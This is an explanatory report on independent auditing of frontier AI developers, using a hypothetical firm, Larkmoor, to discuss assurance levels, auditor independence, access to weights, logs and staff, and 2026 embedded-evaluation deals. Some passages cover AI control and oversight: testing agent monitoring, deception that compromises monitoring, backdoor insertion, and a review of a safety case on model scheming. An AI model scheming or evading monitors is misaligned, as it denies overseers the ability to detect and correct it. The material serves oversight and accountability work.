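The contract should therefore give each check its own date. The auditor needs to inspect the practice network before the runs begin, and the monitoring and permissions before Larkmoor's staff start using the model in their daily work. The claim about customers can wait until shortly before the service goes on sale. If Larkmoor hires an auditor a month before release, the auditor can check only the claim about customers in advance, and should say so in the report. OpenAI seems to have accepted the need for earlier checks. The outside assessments it agreed to in November focus at first on models during training and internal use, according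 to thezvi.

### How much confidence to ask for

Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant mainly asks questions, compares figures and looks for anything odd, then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests records and controls in much more depth and gives an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects, though they may still have missed an error. Both terms describe the accountant's work, not how well the company is run.

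Brundage and colleagues extend this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access covers little more than the model's outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes the weights and full internals. The costs are estimates that the paper describes as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
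|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety cases, samples of logs, past incidents; interviews across several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
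| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records throughout; inspection of premises at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

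At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can say that they tested a system for three weeks and found no sign of a certain ability. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can make positive statements, such as that they reproduced the company's test results. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors may look at anything, and the remaining doubts concern elaborate deception or industry-wide weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases in which the parties do not trust one another at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards.

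As with the Common Criteria, a higher assurance level means a deeper examination, not a safer product. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1 would not be enough for Larkmoor, because Larkmoor's claim depends on the quality of the elicitation, which AAL-1 auditors have little means of judging. AAL-2 auditors could repeat some of the sixty runs, read the logs of the crashed ones and check whether Larkmoor had left out less favourable results. They might still miss runs that Larkmoor had deliberately hidden. None of the levels removes the scientific uncertainty about which test would reveal a danger.

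Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising their methods.

That forecast now looks somewhat early. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, should see or how they should report it. In October the companies and their evaluators were still negotiating over trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators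 work.

The November pilots come closer. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to thezvi. The length and much of the access are similar to AAL-2's, although OpenAI chooses which of its staff the team may speak to. If AAL-2 work is only now beginning, the paper's tentative date of early 2027 for AAL-3 seems optimistic. Brundage and colleagues made that date conditional on large investments starting soon, though, and some of the money has since arrived.

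### What the auditor is there to do

Two auditors with the same scope and assurance level may still have different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, divides outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or reading the argument from evidence to conclusion. At Larkmoor, this might mean rerunning ten of the sixty intrusion tasks. In robustness work, the assessor studies the same safety claim with different methods, such as writing new intrusion tasks or attacking the safeguards. Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a specialist might help Larkmoor write the original intrusion tasks.

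Supplementation can improve a safety case, but it is not auditing. If a firm helps Larkmoor design its tests and later reports on whether they were good enough, it is assessing its own work. Accountants treat this as a threat to independence even when nobody has acted in bad faith. The contract should state which function the outsider will perform, because "tested with external experts" could describe any of the three.

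The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that a model close to one may also need robustness work. This is sensible where resources are short, but slightly circular, because the judgement that a model is far from the threshold usually rests on the developer's own tests. If those tests were weak, repeating them faithfully would give the same false comfort. An auditor with little time would do well to add a few tests of their own.

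### Time, cost and the release schedule

Developers release models faster than auditors can carry out a thorough audit. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists four 2025 evaluation reports on successive OpenAI releases: GPT-4.5 (late February), o3 and o4-mini (mid-April), GPT-5 (early August) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (mid-November). The gaps between them are about 7, 16 and 15 weeks, and would be shorter if the list included models that METR did not evaluate. An AAL-1 audit of a few weeks could fit between two releases, but a four-month audit of GPT-5 that began on the day of METR's report would have ended after METR had reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

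Complicated work also tends to overrun. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days there over three visits, The Indian Express reports, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. An auditor held to the original two days would have had to report without the more complete transcripts, so a contract needs to allow for extra time.

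Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the audit work by how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day. Larkmoor's auditor could then use a quiet month to learn how the incident records work, and spend the weeks before a release on the new model.

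Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time, at least for the largest developers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That money would cover more than a single audit, but it is far above the few million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their highest assurance levels. A small developer might struggle to justify even $300,000 for a short AAL-1 audit.

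An auditor who returns to the same developer every few months understands it better but also comes to depend on it for income.

### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on air and water pollution audits in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain industrial plants there had to have private firms audit their pollution regularly. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, which sent its readings to the state regulator.

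The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some plants to repeat a sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

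The results under the old system were largely fictional. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants.

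The experiment shows that auditors may not report even a simple physical measurement honestly when the company they are checking picks and pays them. Lack of skill could not explain the false readings, because auditors from the same market did much better under different terms. AI auditors make many more judgements than someone measuring smoke, so they can more easily favour a client without quite lying.

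However, the experiment does not show how much changing the payer would achieve on its own, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the chance of a repeat measurement together, and later added the bonus for accuracy. The repeat measurements in particular may be hard to copy. An engineer can take another reading at a chimney, and a second auditor at Larkmoor could recount the crashed runs, so a bonus for accuracy would make sense for that count. But nobody could easily pay a bonus for a correct opinion on whether the elicitation was good enough, because the right answer might not emerge for years, if at all.

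Frontier AI also has few developers and not many more auditors, so random assignment would offer much less choice than it did in Gujarat. The plants there had a regulator that received the readings and could punish the plants. A developer with no such regulator may have little reason to improve after an honest but unfavourable report, unless its customers can refuse to buy.

### Commercial ties in AI evaluation

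On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly for now but thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

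Anthropic and Accenture already had a large business relationship. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that they had agreed the year before to train 30,000 people on Claude so they could help Accenture's clients adopt it. In March 2026 Accenture also announced a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture had projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year.

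On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on embedded evaluators, which later passed 200 signatures. The signatories asked that evaluators, at a minimum, not belong to or answer to frontier AI companies, not have "other significant commercial business with them", and not accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. If Faculty's staff found something that would embarrass Anthropic, their parent company would have a product and a large sales operation at stake, though this doesn't suggest that the staff would falsify a result.

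Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That may well be true, but Accenture gained this knowledge through the same commercial work that creates its conflict of interest.

METR has gone furthest in the other direction. According to its description of its funding, it takes no payment for its assessments, accepts no money from AI companies, and refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. It does use significant free computing credits from developers, which it discloses. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

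Apollo Research does charge developers, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid a fair market price until a better arrangement exists. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. These rules address the cruder conflicts of interest, but not the ordinary wish to be hired again, which the auditors in Gujarat also had.

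A developer might even want to buy its evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its four November assessors, for more than $5 billion, and thezvi relays a report that Goodfire refused. The reported refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but auditors should disclose takeover talks as well as fees.

Refusing payment does not remove all the pressure either, because an evaluator also depends on the developer for access. METR charged no fee for its assessment. It and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also admitted, according to The Indian Express, that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would not solve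 this problem unless the auditor also had a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

### The shortage of qualified auditors

Strict rules on independence might leave nobody to do the audits. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Most people who understand these models well work or have worked for the companies that make them, and many hold shares in those companies. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, says it has to compete directly with developers for staff because the safety arguments it assesses increasingly depend on fine details of how a model was trained.

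The usual limits on income from one client would also be hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would receive 20 per cent from each.

The shortage of experts is real, and it is a good reason to let a former employee or a shareholder contribute to an audit, but a much weaker reason to let such a person lead it. Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees to work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor who holds no direct stake in the company. Everyone involved would disclose their shares. The shortage also does not explain why an evaluator needs a separate sales partnership with the developer.

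Apollo argues that fair payment will help evaluation grow into a proper industry, and it is probably right that donations alone could not fund audits of every frontier model. The difficulty is raising enough money without letting each developer choose which auditors receive it.

Unlike the general public, Larkmoor's customers can choose the auditor and pay the fee themselves, perhaps sharing it with other buyers. The auditor's next job would then depend on the people who rely on the report. Larkmoor would still decide what the auditor was allowed to see.

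## Obtaining access to the developer's evidence

An auditor who receives only the documents in Larkmoor's safety case can check little beyond whether they agree with one another. To check more, the auditor needs to use the model, look at the records behind the summaries and talk to the people who produced them. Larkmoor will have reasons to refuse each request, some of them good.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly had access only to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluations have typically tested versions of a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of models. A year later, the company was preparing office space for outside assessors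 who would also read its internal records.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access, who sees only the model's outputs, can repeat some of Larkmoor's sixty runs and try new intrusion tasks. If the model succeeded without expert help, Larkmoor's claim would be false, and the auditor wouldn't need to know anything about the model's internals to show it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused the task, misunderstood it, or been blocked by one of Larkmoor's filters. Some developers give evaluators a version of the model without its usual refusals. Larkmoor's auditor should ask for one, because the claim is about what the model can do, and a model may be able to do a task it refuses.

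In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than this. They said that auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and train it further to see what it can learn to do. They also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation and training data, to help them choose better tests. Casper also co-wrote Charnock's 2026 paper, which extends the argument from the model to the company that runs it.

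With grey-box access, an auditor might also see the model's raw reasoning (the working it writes out before it answers) or the probability it gave to each possible next word. The reasoning from a failed run could help the auditor tell whether the model was stuck or ran out of time.

An auditor can use the probabilities to detect an ability that a small number of runs would miss. Suppose an intrusion takes three particular commands in a row, and at each step the model gives the right command a probability of 0.2. It will then succeed about once in 125 attempts (0.2³ = 0.008). All sixty of Larkmoor's runs would fail about 62 per cent of the time (0.992^60 ≈ 0.62), but a customer who ran the task 1,000 times would almost certainly get in at least once. Real intrusions have more than one route and are harder to score, so an auditor could seldom calculate the success rate this simply. Still, the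 probabilities can help distinguish a model that nearly has an ability from one that is far from having it.

With white-box access to the weights, the auditor can train the model further on examples of successful intrusions and see how quickly it learns. This is the most direct check on Larkmoor's elicitation report, because a model that starts breaking into networks after a few hours of extra training probably had most of the ability already. A developer can also allow further training through a restricted interface without sharing the weights. White-box access makes the tests stronger, but the auditor still has to run them because a model's abilities can't be read directly from its weights.

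Even complete access to the model would not tell the auditor how Larkmoor chose its 200 incident records.

### Training data, checkpoints, logs, documents and staff

Training data can help explain why the model failed. If Larkmoor trained its model to give up on anything that resembled an intrusion, the sixty failures may reflect that training more than a lack of ability. If Larkmoor removed material about hacking from the data, the model may lack the knowledge, but a customer could supply some of it. Developers worry mainly about sharing such data in bulk, and the auditor does not necessarily need all of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the practice settings for reinforcement learning to see whether they reward unwanted behaviour.

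Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points in training. With these, the auditor can confirm that Larkmoor tested the version it plans to sell, and can give the same tasks to earlier versions. If an earlier checkpoint broke into the practice network and the final one did not, Larkmoor would have to explain the difference. Charnock and colleagues warn that some worrying behaviour can increase during training and then leave no trace in the released model. Checkpoints are also fairly easy to share, since a developer can offer them through an API as it does a released model, and the auditor can test them while training continues.

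Logs are the records that software makes as it runs. From the logs of the sixty runs, the auditor could see which ones crashed, how long each lasted and how far the model got. To find any incident records that Larkmoor left out, the auditor needs to search the system that produced them. An auditor who has only logs cannot give the model a new task to see whether it behaves the same way again. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they could read transcripts of what the agents had done, but Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

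Internal documents often contain doubts that a finished safety case leaves out. The auditor could compare Larkmoor's elicitation report with earlier drafts, the minutes of the meeting that approved it and the results of tests the report doesn't mention. If a reviewer wrote that the time limit was too short, the auditor would have a ready-made defeater and could ask how Larkmoor answered it. Transcripts from a developer's tests may also show that the attacks it used were weak.

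Auditors can interview staff to learn things that nobody wrote down. The engineer who ran the sixty tests, for example, can say which tools she wanted to give the model and why she stopped when she did, which helps show whether the elicitation was good enough. Interviews also help the auditor judge whether the documents describe what people really do. But employees may speak less freely when an auditor is present, and Charnock and colleagues note that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels the auditor can't see.

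Checking some claims also requires access to live systems. Larkmoor's argument from daily use assumes that its monitoring would have caught an attempted intrusion. The auditor could test this by staging a harmless imitation of one and seeing whether anyone noticed. Larkmoor could build a copy of its monitoring for the auditor to test remotely, but the auditor would struggle to verify that the copy matched a system that Larkmoor's engineers changed every week. Live tests can set off false alarms, so the two sides need to agree on how to label them. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's monitoring of its own agents.

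### What developers fear

Developers have good reason to worry about security, because a remote auditor needs login credentials that work over the internet. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation. An intruder with an auditor's credentials could copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling the model later. The theft would be more damaging if the auditor had grey-box or white-box access.

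Moving the auditor into the developer's offices reduces that risk but increases the risk that the auditor learns things unrelated to the audit, because people who work on site overhear conversations and see screens. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. Much of a developer's competitive advantage is knowing how to train a model well, and a visitor could remember that knowledge without copying any files.

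Developers also have legal and reputational worries about audits. A document written for an audit may later have to be disclosed in a lawsuit. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An auditor may also find that a safeguard the developer has praised in public doesn't work. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one may suffer bad publicity that a more secretive competitor avoids.

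Secrecy and security are reasons to control how an auditor sees sensitive material. Fear of embarrassment is a much weaker reason to withhold it, since an audit is informative only if its findings could embarrass the developer. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk, but they suggest ways to manage it, such as agreeing beforehand on how to publish findings and respond to court orders.

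### Secure rooms, company devices and tiered disclosure

Other industries have long let outsiders examine confidential material without taking it away. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room on the bank's premises and have read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, one side's experts may have to read the other's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, where they can't copy it and staff log every inspection.

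Larkmoor could set up a similar room. The auditor would run tests on the weights and read raw logs there, on a Larkmoor computer that had no outside internet connection and recorded every file the auditor opened. Larkmoor could limit the auditor's access to systems within the agreed scope and keep the desk away from unrelated teams. Staff would screen any material before it left the building. Because the auditor would remember confidential information, the contract could bar them from joining a competitor for a year. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

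These controls also give Larkmoor some power over the audit. If it owns the computer and logs every search, it can see what the auditor suspects and prepare an answer in advance. If it can delete or withhold the auditor's notes, it can weaken the report. The contract should limit who at Larkmoor may read the activity logs and for what purpose. A lawyer acting for neither side could hold a copy of the notes, so that Larkmoor could not remove anything unnoticed and the auditor could not publish a secret.

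Tiered disclosure gives a small group all of the audit's findings and other readers less detail. Larkmoor's board might receive the full report, and a buyer's security team might receive a confidential version with the evidence for the intrusion claim. The public might receive a summary without details that would help an attacker. This works well when the auditor writes every version and can say in the shortest one whether the omitted material would change a reader's view. If Larkmoor edits the summary, outside readers may reasonably wonder whether it removed trade secrets or unfavorable findings.

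### The arrangements of 2026

Several developers and evaluators have now tried some of these methods. In July and August, METR and Redwood conducted a pilot at OpenAI that appears to have been separate from their Hugging Face investigation. CNA reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

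According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, has since begun to work out how this arrangement will work.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on their task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The individual agreements are narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed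 claims, specific models and set periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest public account of any of the four agreements' terms.

| Arrangement | Duration | Staff | Systems seen | Who may be interviewed | Grounds for withholding | Redaction | Right to say what was not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | July 21 to August 11 | One researcher each | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Not reported | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a public summary | They could not independently disclose the redactions |
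| Anthropic's pledge | Ongoing | An embedded team; size not reported | Permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six people | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning traces, monitoring systems | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including when OpenAI declines to confirm what staff said |
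| METR at OpenAI, from November | Not reported | Not reported | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not reported | Not reported; access is "agreed" in advance | Confidential information | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Number not stated; OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents | The published terms do not mention interviews | None listed; OpenAI decides on each further request | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, including which requests OpenAI declined |
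| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside | Model internals during training runs | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information | Not reported |

Unlike the rest, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is closer to supplementation than to an audit, and a buyer should not count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

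Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Larkmoor's model would be internal-only until it went on sale, so under the same term its auditor could publish nothing about it before release, however serious the findings. OpenAI has softened this restriction by agreeing that the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. A customer deciding whether to buy would still have to ask for the results privately.

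Auditors' right to say what was missing, on the other hand, has improved quickly. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. In November, Transluce obtained the right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Larkmoor's auditor asked to search the whole incident system and received only the 200 records, the same right would let it tell readers, who would then know to give the argument from daily use less weight.

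### Attestation in Apollo's agreement

Under an unusual term of its agreement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. An attestation is the developer's statement that a fact is true, which the auditor has not established for itself. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

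Imagine the same rule at Larkmoor. During an interview, an engineer tells the auditor that the team decided not to extend the time limit because it expected the model to succeed if it had longer. What the auditor can publish depends on what happens next:

- The auditor finds a message in which the team made that decision. The auditor can now report the fact as a finding, subject to redaction, because it no longer rests on the interview.
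- The auditor finds nothing in writing, but Larkmoor attests that the engineer's account is true. The report can include the fact as Larkmoor's own statement.
- The auditor finds nothing, and Larkmoor declines to attest. The report can say that Larkmoor declined an attestation and that the auditor is therefore less sure about the elicitation, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

In the last case, readers learn that something is missing but can't tell whether it was trivial or would have invalidated the safety case. The reasons behind a decision are especially likely to fall into this category, because people often explain them in conversation without recording them.

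The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, exaggerate or talk about projects they only half understand, and a developer should have a chance to correct them before a rumour appears in an audit report. Journalists and financial auditors also look for a second source. But here the second source can be the developer, which has an interest in the answer. Readers should therefore give more weight to an attestation that hurts the company than to one that helps it. If Larkmoor confirms something embarrassing, it is probably true, but when it confirms that its engineers tested the model thoroughly, it is only repeating its original claim more formally.

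Asking for an attestation can also expose the person who spoke to the auditor. If only three engineers worked on the time limit, Larkmoor could easily guess which one it was. A careful auditor would use what staff say mainly to find written evidence, and would look for a log or document before asking the company to confirm anything.

### "Employee-like access"

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.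 If an OpenAI employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In October, METR proposed that outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR's November assessment will instead take place within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which OpenAI left undefined, as Mother Jones complained.

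OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers independent assessment of safety controls. thezvi found it plausible that the programme met those commitments, but thought it did not meet the commitments Altman made.

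The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who needed approval to speak to colleagues and could not read their messages would struggle to do most jobs. The assessments may still be useful, since a narrow claim may need only narrow access. Transluce wants to know how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, and can learn a good deal from the tests, the transcripts and the models. It expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027. Narrow access is a bigger handicap when the auditor is looking for problems that nobody anticipated when setting the scope. For that work, Charnock and colleagues propose a better default, in which the developer gives evaluators whatever they ask for unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing.

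### The October dismissals

A right to interview staff is of little use if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents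 think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three researchers warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Its first statement accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi). On October 9 it said that a thorough investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of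 trust’*, OpenAI said that it agreed with the letter on the importance of monitoring, remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising their contracts.

The two sides have not published enough to confirm either account. OpenAI has not described the breach and said it didn't think a public back-and-forth would be productive, while the researchers say they never received specific allegations. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four assessors announced in November. Even so, Korbak thought the terms showed OpenAI quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

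Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who had followed the affair might well hesitate before answering an assessor's question. OpenAI can legitimately punish leaks, but its staff need to know what they can tell an assessor without it being treated as a leak. Before the auditor arrives, Larkmoor could remove much of the doubt by stating in writing which employees may answer questions, what they may show, and that nobody will lose their job for answering truthfully within those limits. The auditor should ask to see that document and make sure the staff have seen it too.

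## Checking the argument in the safety case

An auditor can check the argument in a safety case before running any tests. This can save work, because if a step in the argument fails, there may be no test result that could support the claim as the developer worded it.

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a detailed review of a Google DeepMind safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind had published the case in May 2025, and argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally.

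Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on published documents and did not test the model. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind.

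### The Assurance 2.0 method

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021 for writing and examining safety cases. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so its praise for the method is not quite independent.

Assurance 2.0 keeps the usual tree of claims and evidence but requires the developer to justify every connection in it. The developer has to explain why a set of sub-claims is enough to support a larger claim, for example by showing that they cover every case, and why a test result bears on the sub-claim it supports. When a step relies on a general method, which Assurance 2.0 calls a theory, the reviewer checks that the conditions for using that method hold. At Larkmoor, the developer would have to explain why its sixty tasks resemble the intrusions a customer might attempt.

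The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A developer can leave a doubt about the argument (a "defeater") unanswered only if it has assessed the remaining risk and explained why it accepts that risk.

The six reviewers first read DeepMind's case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. Together, their notes already contained many of the concerns that the structured work later developed, and the more experienced reviewers spotted the most. An auditor with little time could therefore learn a good deal by giving the case to two or three experts for a day. The reviewers did not follow up some of their early doubts in the structured work. For example, they had noticed that the case treated scheming as an all-or-nothing ability, when it might be partial.

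### The claim and the decision it supports

In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It was more cautious in the text of its paper, where it addressed only harm through scheming and, in the abstract, called the model "almost certainly incapable". Read literally, the diagram's claim also covered accidents and deliberate misuse, for which DeepMind offered no argument. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding the missing arguments.

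They also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud business. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across Google.

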